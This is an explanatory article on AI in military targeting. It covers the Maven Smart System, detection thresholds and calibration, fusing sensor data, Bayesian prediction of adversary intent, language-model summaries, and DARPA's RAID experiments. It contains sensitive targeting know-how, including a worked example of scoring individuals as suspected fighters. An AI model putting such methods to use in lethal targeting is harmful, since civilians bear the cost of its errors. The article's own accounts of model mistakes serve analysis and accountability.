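# AI in the military kill chain: predicting an adversary, recommending a response, and answering for the result

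## The kill chain and what AI is asked to do in it

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, strikes it and checks the result. The term is slang, but the U.S. Air Force's official doctrine, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most of the list goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted in October 1996 that within a few decades it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), his line became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

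Several armed forces now use AI software for most of these steps. The software marks objects in images, estimates what an opponent is about to do, and proposes targets and responses for a person to approve or reject. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence, targeting and command, which American forces used heavily in the 2026 war with Iran.

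### Six steps, one launcher

Suppose two countries are at war, and one of them hides a truck that carries and fires ballistic missiles in farmland behind the front.

The find step starts when the other side's radar satellite passes over and detects a large vehicle beside a tree line that was empty the day before. At this point the vehicle is only a potential target. The satellite was covering that area because commanders must decide in advance which targets matter and which areas to watch, and the Air Force tells them not to ask for unfocused detection.

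To fix it, staff send a drone for a closer look. They need to identify the vehicle, since a crane or a fuel lorry might look much the same on radar, and locate it precisely enough to aim a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay within reach. In the track step, the drone follows the truck as it drives off towards a barn. If cloud hides the truck for ten minutes, staff may have to fix it again, or find it again.

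The fourth step has the confusing name "target". Staff decide what effect they want, match an aircraft and a munition to it, and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. They check the site against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) and the law of war, then seek approval. The Air Force notes that this step can take longer than any other because it has so many requirements. The engage step is shorter. Staff confirm that the vehicle is hostile, and the order goes to an aircrew, who must receive and understand it. In the assess step, a sensor returns to the barn, and analysts ask whether the weapon hit, whether the wreck is a launcher, and whether to strike again.

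Real cases don't always follow this sequence. An armed drone that spots the truck itself can complete the find and fix steps almost simultaneously. Staff can also work backwards through recorded footage to trace a vehicle to the base it came from, as American forces did in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The launcher turned up during operations, so attacking it counts as dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff take targets from a list, study them, and write them into the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions for a given period. Most planning cycles last 72 to 96 hours. An air headquarters usually has five orders in progress at once, from one that analysts are assessing to one that is still a statement of objectives.

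This distinction depends on timing, and the Air Force says it is a mistake to treat it as one between fixed and mobile targets. A bridge, for example, becomes urgent if an enemy column is about to cross it sooner than planned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), in their manual on joint targeting, describe "on-call" targets, which planners prepare in advance and crews attack once somebody locates them. They also describe targets that were already on the list but that nobody expected to strike that day. Only "unanticipated" targets come as a real surprise.

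Dynamic targeting follows essentially the same steps in much less time, and a headquarters may have to finish them in minutes. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standard of rigour in both categories, but acknowledge that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it.

### Why armed forces want a shorter chain

The most obvious reason is that targets move. The Joint Chiefs describe information about a mobile target's location as perishable. A launcher that can leave in half an hour can escape a targeting process that takes two hours.

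*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes an air strike aimed at Saddam Hussein on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m., somebody reported him in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber received new orders at 2:48 and had bombed the site by 3:00. About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the aircraft changed course, so most of the delay lay in handling information and deciding, which software might shorten. But Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. Either the report was wrong, which calls for more checking, or the strike took too long, which calls for more speed.

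Analysts also have more data than they can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an executive of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but even a tenth of that figure would be 8.5 years. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such tools analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

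Commanders also want to decide before the opponent does. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools let leaders decide faster than the enemy could react, and that the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports both claims and adds that it was unclear how and to what extent American forces were using the tools.

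Acting faster leaves less time to coordinate. According to Air Force doctrine, the risks include friendly fire, harm to non-combatants, two units striking the same target, and a crew attacking with whatever munition it happens to carry. Commanders must weigh these against the risk of losing the target. The doctrine also warns that staff absorbed in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing", hitting one target after another with no strategy.

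### From Project Maven to the war in Iran

Maven began with the video problem. In April 2017 Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed the Department of Defense memo that founded the team, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its algorithms were to look for 38 classes of object, chiefly for the fight against Islamic State, a Department of Defense news story reported at the time. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) recounts how Google, an early contractor, left after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industry partner, and the project grew from labelling objects in footage into a platform on which a user can pick a target, compare weapons and order a strike. On 9 March 2026, nine days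 into the bombing of Iran, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it stable funding in the Pentagon's budget, according to a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026). Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the war's first 96 hours, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). By September, officials said it had contributed to 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and its users had doubled since January to more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

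Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. That rate doesn't show how long people spent considering each target, because regional commands keep databases of targets for their war plans, and a campaign's opening days can draw on that earlier work. Neither official count separates planned targets from ones that appeared during the fighting, so outsiders can't tell how much time the software saved. The counts also don't measure accuracy; the first day's strikes, for example, included a school in Minab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the American campaign in Somalia and found no evidence that early Maven tools reduced harm to civilians. The study covers only one theatre and an older generation of tools, so it settles little about the current platform, but it does mean that anyone who claims an improvement needs to show evidence for it.

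### What the software produces

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists the jobs that AI tools now do in nearly every step of targeting. During find, fix and track, the tools combine data from many sources and spot, classify and follow objects and people. In the target step, they draft and test courses of action, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage. After the strike, they help to assess it. AI does the least in the engage step, at least in the demonstrations that CSIS describes, where the user orders the strike and the platform passes the order on.

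The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2024) describes the outputs of such software as analyses, recommendations and predictions. To follow a strike from sensor to weapon, it helps to divide them slightly more finely, into detections, predictions, target nominations and recommended responses, because a person has to check each in a different way.

A detection is a claim about what is at a location now. Maven displays it as a labeled yellow box around an object in a satellite or drone image. If Maven labels a truck in farmland as a missile launcher, an analyst can check the label by looking from another angle or with another sensor.

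A prediction is about something that has not happened yet, such as the truck leaving the barn within the hour and firing tonight, so a second look cannot confirm it in time. Large language models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text, now do part of this work. They can summarise, answer questions and make proposals in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that handles American satellite intelligence, said that the models help analysts to interpret an adversary's intent and can pick out patterns across thousands of detections.

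A target nomination proposes that an object or person be considered for attack. It adds a judgement to the detection, for example that a truck belongs to the enemy, serves a military purpose and is worth attacking. In American joint doctrine, a nomination opens a file on the target, and staff must still develop and validate the target. The added judgement is far less reliable when the target is a person. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an invented story that the casualty-monitoring group Airwars built around real technologies, features an army that scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing force. A man named Christo scores seven, which is the threshold, and an analyst has three minutes to review his translated posts, contacts and movements before confirming. The story offers no error rate, but it illustrates well how people can come to treat a score that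 summarises weak evidence as a statement of what somebody is.

A recommended response is a proposed action. For the launcher, it might be to send a particular aircraft with a particular bomb, arriving in nine minutes, with two slower options ranked below it. It could also be an alternative to a strike, such as jamming or moving friendly troops out of range. In public demonstrations of Maven, users compare strike options by time, distance and fuel. Any such ranking depends on a decision about how much weight to give time relative to the other factors, and whoever accepts the top option also accepts that decision, usually without having seen it.

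All four can appear on a screen as a symbol with a number beside it, so it is easy to mistake confidence in one for confidence in another. A 95 per cent score that an object is a launcher, for example, is not evidence that it will fire tonight.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that informs or advises the person making a decision. An autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it without a person choosing that target. In the launcher example, an officer who approves a strike from a ranked list is using decision support. If the same army sends up a drone that circles over the farmland and dives on anything matching a stored profile of a launcher, the army is using an autonomous weapon, even if both systems use the same image-recognition model.

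The amount of AI in a system does not determine which category it belongs to. The ICRC says many air-defence systems count as autonomous weapons even though they run on simple rules. A decision support system may send information to a weapon without counting as an autonomous weapon, provided a human decides. According to the ICRC (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision.

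The distinction matters because many of the rules that governments debate, and some that companies write, concern weapons that choose their own targets. A limit on those weapons doesn't apply to Maven as long as somebody approves each strike, and Cooper has said that humans will always make the final decision. For example, CSIS reports that the AI company Anthropic's terms for supplying Claude, the language model in Maven, restricted its use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS also reports that press accounts place Claude in Maven during the Iran war, which could be true without any breach of those terms.

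Whether decision support needs its own rules is unsettled. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) recommended that states consider a separate multilateral process for it, while recognising trade-offs between the possible approaches. Much of the existing debate about autonomous weapons also applies to decision support, since human oversight and accountability are central to both. But decision support raises other problems that those talks have barely touched. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a report from the University of Southern Denmark, treats decisions on force as a process with many layers, which seems right. By the time an officer approves the strike on the barn, software may have influenced where the drone looked, which vehicle was marked with a box and which aircraft headed the list. A rule that only requires a human to make the final decision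 would not cover these earlier influences.

### Three rules of targeting law

The ICRC states that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. Three of its rules apply to nearly every strike. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or carry out a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to call off the strike if it becomes apparent that it would break the law.

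In the launcher example, distinction depends mostly on the fix step, where staff establish that the truck is not a farmer's. Proportionality comes up in the target step, when they ask who else is in or near the barn. Precautions apply throughout. If the drone shows a family walking into the barn while the aircraft is on its way, the people in charge have to reconsider the strike.

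## Bringing sensor feeds and databases into one system

To strike the launcher in the barn, an officer needs a radar image, drone video, the no-strike list, and the positions of friendly troops and nearby aircraft. American staff used to look these up in separate programs. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the work had run through eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right" (quoted by CSIS). By September he was saying that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

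Project Maven is a programme that includes computer-vision models for recognising objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform within it that displays the models' results alongside other data. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles American satellite intelligence, produced the vision models, while a separate organisation, Stanley's office, managed the platform and paid for its licences.

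### From the feeds to the map

In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources connected to Maven, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists satellites, drones, ground radar, intercepted signals and social media posts among the inputs. In December 2025 the Army's task force for southern Europe and Africa added a commercial news-alert service. The number of sources is a poor guide to how reliable the combined picture is, because a minute-old radar track and a social media feed each count as one source.

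Engineers first have to make the feeds compatible. Many sensors use their own data formats, and software can compare positions and times only if they refer to the same grid and clock.

Computer-vision models then search the imagery. According to Sandboxx, they are convolutional neural networks, which learn from labelled examples which patterns of pixels correspond to which kinds of object. Wikipedia's article *Project Maven* says the training set contains at least 4 million hand-labelled images of military objects. For each object it finds, such a model typically outputs a box, a class (such as "truck") and a score, and Maven adds a location.

 

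Sandboxx adds that Maven tells friendly forces, enemies and civilians apart. Trucks would be a better test of that claim than tanks, which few civilians drive. The same model of truck can carry missiles or food, and its shape doesn't show who owns it.

The system must next work out which detections belong to the same object. CSIS and Sandboxx describe the result of this step in Maven but not the method, so the example here follows the textbook approach. Suppose the radar satellite detects a large vehicle at 6:10, and a drone films a truck 12 kilometres away at 6:25. One truck could have covered that distance at 48 kilometres an hour, so the two detections may match. If the drone had filmed the truck at 6:13, the speed required would have been 240 kilometres an hour, and the software should treat it as a second vehicle. When a match is plausible, length, heading and radio signals help to confirm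 it or rule it out.

If the software mistakes two vehicles for one, it can attach a launcher's history to a farmer's lorry while the launcher drives off unwatched. If it records one launcher as two, staff may send two aircraft after it or conclude that the enemy has more launchers than it does.

The matched objects appear on a shared map, with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes for friendly forces or no-strike zones. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study of how the Army developed the platform, reports that what users see depends on their role and clearance. This makes the map easier to share with allies, but it also means two officers can see different things when looking at the same field.

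Analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels. At this stage they are only confirming that the box marked "launcher" contains a launcher.

Sandboxx traces the digital transfer of strike orders to a 2020 test in which Maven sent them to a rocket launcher. By 2023 Maven was generating fire missions through the Army's artillery software in real operations, and in June 2025 it gained a link to the Army's flight-planning system. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes one source of mistakes but also a moment when somebody might have noticed that the coordinates were wrong.

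### Confidence scores and thresholds

A detection model usually gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance that the label is right only if developers have compared scores with the truth on many images and found that about nine in ten objects scoring 0.9 were labelled correctly. Engineers call this calibration, and it holds only for conditions like those in the test. A model calibrated on summer images may mislabel a snow-covered tractor and still give that label a very high score.

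Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score below which the software shows nothing. Take an invented case in which a morning's imagery contains 1,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers:

| Threshold | Launchers shown | Launchers missed | Other vehicles shown as launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 90 |

Lowering the threshold finds three more launchers but adds 80 false alarms. At two minutes a box, an analyst needs about half an hour to check the boxes flagged at the higher threshold and more than three hours to check those flagged at the lower one. If the analyst has only half an hour, the lower threshold may not help much.

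The higher threshold has a less visible cost. An analyst can reject a false positive, but nobody reviews a box that never appeared.

The right threshold depends on how the force will use the results. A force searching for missiles that could hit a city tonight might accept 90 wrong boxes, provided that people check them first. A force that will act on the label with little further checking needs a much higher threshold, and preferably a second sensor. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a better model or better images.

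### How accurate the detections are

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a Bloomberg report in February 2024. People in the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that did most to develop the platform, correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Developers have had time to replace those models since, so the figures may not describe the current system. They also don't show how often the models mistook lorries for tanks.

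Probasco's interviews give a similar picture without numbers. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on people noticing the drop, which is harder in a war because nobody can check the results against known target locations, as the organisers of an exercise can.

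CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since 2024, and that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. It gives no error rate to support either claim, and some of its evidence comes from unpublished Palantir documents. The improvement is plausible, given how far computer vision has come, but its size is unclear.

### What the measured gains measure

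The most cited gain comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps practised finding, checking and firing on targets. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds, and developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco reports that the corps's cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

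This is impressive if true, but hard to check because Probasco relied on interviews and on watching one exercise, and she deliberately left out operational details. The comparison is also between practice targets and a real war.

The figures from Iran come from combat. CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what it says was possible before Maven. An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) gives her account as a rise from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

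Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on American television that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that would be a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar's company sells the product, and he didn't explain which parts of planning he was counting.

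Some sources also overstate figures when repeating them. In Probasco's account, Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Sandboxx states that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

Maven grew from a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 to 100,000 in September 2026. Some of them have little to do with strikes. The Marine Corps, for example, now files its routine situation reports through a Maven application, according to Terrill.

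Like the official strike counts, these figures measure output or use, not correctness. A headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets has the same output whether it gets 20 or 200 of them wrong. To measure accuracy, someone would have to sample the strikes, establish what was at each site and publish the share of mistakes. GZERO Media reports Manson's warning that the pace is eroding the ability to cross-check. If she is right, some of the gain in speed may come from checking less.

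### What language models add

Much of what an intelligence staff handles is text rather than imagery. Terrill reports that, according to officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages a day. Reading that much at two minutes a page would take about 25,000 people working eight hours a day. People will therefore never read most of those pages, and officers may see their contents only in summaries.

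Palantir connects language models to Maven through a software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes several tools built on it. One lets users question documents they have uploaded, another provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and software, and a third lets staff build functions without writing code. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, detections from drone sensors went into Maven and then to an AI agent, a language model that can use connected tools to carry out several steps. The agent produced insights and suggested what to do next.

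In that example, a vision model mislabels a lorry as a launcher with a confidence score of 0.6. The agent then includes it in a sentence about "three launchers moving north" and omits the score, so the reader can't see that the label was uncertain. Daitzman argues more generally in *When a Guess Becomes a Target* that a language model can turn stale data into a plausible summary. Designers can reduce the problem by having the agent link each statement to its evidence and include the score, though a busy reader still has to open the link to check the evidence.

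Language models also do work that doesn't involve targets. Maven includes a tool for searching the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign governments, a notoriously slow task.

### From Claude to Grok and other models

According to CSIS, Claude was the first of the leading language models on the Pentagon's classified networks. After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the Pentagon began moving to other suppliers. Vincent reported in September that the transition was nearly complete (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

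Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) names only OpenAI as the replacement, while Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own machines. Sankar's list is probably more reliable because Palantir does the integration, but he didn't say which model does which job.

The evidence about xAI's model, Grok, comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres, and on 15 June 2026 the government asked a federal court in Mississippi to dismiss the case. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) relies on a sworn declaration by Stanley, who called Grok's continued operation a matter of "paramount national security".

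The government's lawyers wrote that Grok, through Maven, had enabled the 2,000 strikes of the war's first 96 hours. But *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) quotes Stanley as crediting "MSS (Maven Smart Systems) frontier workflows", and the AFP report in Space War, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, also has him crediting Maven. Stanley then praised the efficiency that Grok had made possible. So he swore that Grok contributed, which is a weaker claim than the lawyers made.

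Grok's contribution is unclear. According to Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, Stanley listed functions such as writing reports, planning, logistics forecasts and analysis of an adversary's positions. Daitzman concludes that the public record doesn't establish that Grok selected targets or authorised strikes, which seems right. The declaration also doesn't fit easily with the CSIS account, in which Claude had powered Maven's language functions up to that point. Perhaps the two models were running in different parts of the platform. The government also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because it was arguing for keeping xAI's power on.

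Two language models can summarise the same report differently, omit different details and fail on different questions, so tests of Maven with Claude are little guide to how it performs with Grok. Sankar said that switching models hadn't disrupted operations, but uninterrupted service doesn't show how accurate the new models are, and an outsider would still want to see their error rates.

### Similar systems elsewhere

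NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, and its operational command was using it by January 2026, according to Il Foglio and Sandboxx. Controls on who sees what matter even more in an alliance, because members don't share everything with one another.

Ukraine's Delta does a similar job under harsher conditions. It combines reports from drones, satellites and people on the ground in a map that soldiers can open on a laptop or phone. Lattice, from the American company Anduril, also combines sensor data into one picture, but it was designed to direct drones and other machines too. These products can overlap. Anduril announced an Army command-and-control award of up to $1.8 billion in October 2026, and Palantir software is part of that system's data layer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

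Much less is public about China. The Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military describes a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them. The concept's place in doctrine doesn't show that China has a working system, and an American assessment of a rival's plans should be read with caution.

### How joined data can mislead

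Joining data lets staff catch errors that would stay hidden in separate systems. For example, staff who see a drone image and an old record on the same screen can notice that the two conflict. But joining data also creates new errors.

The first problem is that some of the combined data may be out of date. Palantir describes Maven's picture as live, which may be true of a drone feed, but a database entry behind the same map could be ten years old. If staff recorded a building as a barracks and it later became a clinic, a new satellite image will still show a building where the database has one, and the match can look like confirmation that it is a barracks. A database failure also played a part in the strike on the school in Minab. Displaying the date of the last check beside each record would help, as long as somebody has the time and the duty to recheck old ones.

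Some data sources never reach the map. Stanley said that the Iran war had exposed the need for a better view of the Pentagon's own munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. The system had helped to strike thousands of targets, but it evidently lacked good data on the remaining munitions. Classification causes similar gaps, as do rules that restrict data sharing, which American government auditors criticised in 2025. These gaps are dangerous because an empty area of the map looks the same whether nothing is there or the relevant database has not been connected.

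The third fault is counting the same information twice. Suppose an informant tells two agencies that a launcher is in the barn, and each files a report. Before the reports, staff put the chance at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. The informant is four times as likely to say this if the launcher is there as if it isn't, so one report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If the software treats the second report as independent, it multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 16 to 9, or 64 per cent, even though both reports come from the same person.

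The Scarlet Dragon result has also been repeated in other sources. CSIS quotes Probasco's comparison of 20 people with 2,000, and Sandboxx quotes a Palantir architect who had seen "stats" with the same two numbers. A reader could easily mistake the original result and these two quotations for three measurements, but they probably all go back to one.

The remedy is to record where each report originated and count reports with a common origin only once. This is hard in intelligence work because agencies often hide a source's identity from one another to protect the source.

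## Predicting what an adversary will do next

Counting each report once gives staff a better estimate of whether the launcher is in the barn. They still don't know whether its crew will fire tonight, drive to another barn or wait for fuel. Those are questions about the crew's plans, and sensors can only pick up the traces those plans leave. Intelligence staffs worked on such questions by hand long before they had software, and most automated methods take over part of their routine.

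### Courses of action and indicators

A course of action is a worked-out option for what a force could do. Staff preparing for a battle write out several for the enemy, then pick the most likely and the most dangerous, which often differ. Suppose a neighbouring country moves a brigade to a river on the border. Staff may think the brigade will most likely hold an exercise and go home, and that the most dangerous thing it could do is cross the river within three days. A commander who prepares only for the exercise could lose the river line, but treating every exercise as an invasion will wear out the troops.

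Staff then list indicators, which are things they could observe that are more common under one course of action than another. For the invented brigade, the list might look like this:

| Observation | If it is an exercise | If it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tents and field kitchens go up | Always | Always |
| Bridging equipment moves to the river | Often, because crews practise with it | Nearly always |
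| Live shells pile up near the guns | Sometimes | Usually |
| Soldiers' families leave the garrison town | Hardly ever | Sometimes |

The tents are useless as an indicator, even when a satellite photographs them clearly. The families are the most informative indicator, but if they stay, that proves little, because many attackers would leave them there to avoid giving the plan away. Staff tie each indicator to a place and a time, such as the two roads to the river on the second night, and ask for a drone to watch there, so a wrong guess at this stage wastes a flight.

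### What one indicator is worth

Plan recognition means working out someone's plan from the actions seen so far. The usual mathematical tool is Bayesian inference, which combines a prior, the probability of each plan before the new evidence, with how likely that evidence would be under each plan.

Suppose that 5 per cent of mobilisations like this one end in an attack and the rest are exercises. Live shells pile up in 80 per cent of real preparations and 20 per cent of exercises. Out of 1,000 mobilisations, 50 would be real, and 40 of those would show the shells. The other 950 would be exercises, and 190 of those would show them too. So if a drone films the shells, the chance of an attack is 40 out of 230:

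(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17 per cent

The commander needs to know how often a sighting of the indicator is followed by an attack. The 80 per cent figure is the share of attacks that show the indicator, so it doesn't answer that question. The sighting has still more than tripled the estimated probability of an attack, which is a good reason to send another drone but not to start a war.

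Suppose staff then see a second, independent sign that also appears in 80 per cent of real preparations and 20 per cent of exercises. Of the 50 real preparations, 32 would show both signs, and so would 38 of the 950 exercises. The estimated chance of a real preparation rises to 32 out of 70, or 46 per cent. If the second report only repeats the first source, the estimate stays at 17 per cent.

Two drones that film the same pile of shells are separate sensors, but their footage counts as only one independent sighting. Different signs can also occur together for an innocent reason. Large exercises may involve both live shells and bridging equipment, so an exercise that shows one usually shows the other. In that case, the correct figure is below 46 per cent.

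The prior matters just as much. One sighting raises the estimated chance of an attack to about 4 per cent if 1 per cent of mobilisations end in one, and to 50 per cent if 20 per cent do. Two analysts who agree on how strongly the shells point to an attack can therefore disagree on how likely it is, and more imagery of the shells will not settle the disagreement.

### Routines, tracks and games

Other methods supply evidence for this calculation or replace part of it. Pattern-of-life analysis records when and where people and vehicles usually move, and anomaly detection flags departures from that routine. If a fuel lorry that visits the barn every Monday turns up on a Thursday night, the software can flag the visit but can't explain it. The crew may be about to fire, or Monday's driver may have been ill.

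The method works best on habits, because a person's routine repeats hundreds of times and gives the software much more to learn from than a decision to invade does. Business Standard's *The hyperwar is here* (2026) describes how American and Israeli intelligence located Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before killing him on 28 February 2026. They reportedly combined hacked surveillance feeds and communications data with a long-term analysis of behaviour. The details are hard to confirm, but the method is plausible. Some armies also use behavioural data to score individuals as suspected fighters, which is a judgement about who somebody is rather than a forecast of what they will do.

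A model can also learn from tracks, the recorded positions, speeds and headings of vehicles or aircraft, each labelled with what the vehicle or aircraft did next. Predicting where a truck will be in ten minutes is fairly easy, since its speed and the available roads limit where it can go. The U.S. Air Force has experimented with automated target tracking and with predicting where to point sensors next, according to its intelligence chief in ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*. Inferring a purpose is much harder, because an aircraft on patrol and one going to bomb a port may fly identically for twenty minutes. The training data may also contain thousands of patrols for every attack. A model that labelled every flight a patrol would then be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would never warn of an attack.

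Game-theoretic search starts from the opponent's options and assumes that the opponent chooses well. Say an attacking brigade can cross at a bridge or a ford, and the defenders can guard only one. Crossing at an unguarded bridge is worth 3 points to the attackers, crossing at an unguarded ford is worth 1, and a guarded crossing is worth nothing. If the defenders always guard the bridge, the attackers will use the ford. The defenders do best to guard the bridge three-quarters of the time, and the attackers do best to use the ford three-quarters of the time. The attackers are therefore more likely to use the ford, even though the bridge is worth more, because the defenders usually guard the bridge.

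This method needs no data from past battles, but its probabilities depend on points that the analysts chose. If the opposing president has promised to hold a parade on the bridge, the bridge's value may be 10, which changes the probabilities. The opposing commander may also be tired or misinformed and choose badly.

### Language models as readers of intelligence

A language model doesn't need a list of indicators. Staff can give it hundreds of reports and ask what the brigade intends to do. Maven's former technology chief described roughly this kind of help with interpreting intent. The model's best use may be suggesting a course of action that nobody in the room had thought of. But, as with its summaries, a wrong reading can sound as plausible as a correct one.

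American forces reportedly nearly acted on such a reading in spring 2026. CNN's account, which relies on four anonymous sources, appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and at greater length in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined open sources with intercepted signals and wrongly identified the material as nuclear weapon components. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials reexamined the report and found the mistake.

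CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The chatbot was wrong about the cargo, and any conclusion about what the shippers intended depended on what the cargo was. The formatting step probably made things worse, since officers are used to trusting documents in that format.

### RAID, a test against human staffs

Between 2004 and 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) to predict an enemy's moves in street fighting. The software combined several of the methods above. A Bayesian network linked the actions of enemy teams to their likely goals and emotions, a game search worked through moves and countermoves, and a separate module looked for deception. The output included the enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves, each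 with a likelihood.

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005. In a simulated city, a commander with 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles fought 20 insurgent teams controlled by five experienced wargamers. Each mission ran twice with the same commander, several days apart, once with advice from a staff of four experts and once with advice from RAID. The wargamers didn't know which they were facing, and said afterwards that they couldn't tell.

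The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. That is weak evidence that RAID was better, because a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 18 about 24 per cent of the time. In the second experiment the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, and Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81 per cent, below the 95 per cent researchers usually want. A fairer conclusion is that RAID did about as well as four experts, which was the programme's stated goal and quite an achievement for 2005. The scores also measure more than prediction, because RAID recommended moves too and the commander had to follow its general advice.

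RAID forecast the insurgents' movements over the next 30 minutes with half the human staff's average error in distance. It also spotted demoralised teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff did. In one game it identified a "cowardly" team on the commander's flank. The commander chose not to reinforce the flank, and the team never attacked. Feints were harder to detect. The insurgents attempted nine, of which RAID caught four and the staff three.

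Both sides knew the position, strength and movement of every unit throughout, as in chess. The organisers chose this partly to keep the problem manageable for software at an early stage of development, but it removes most of what makes prediction hard in war.

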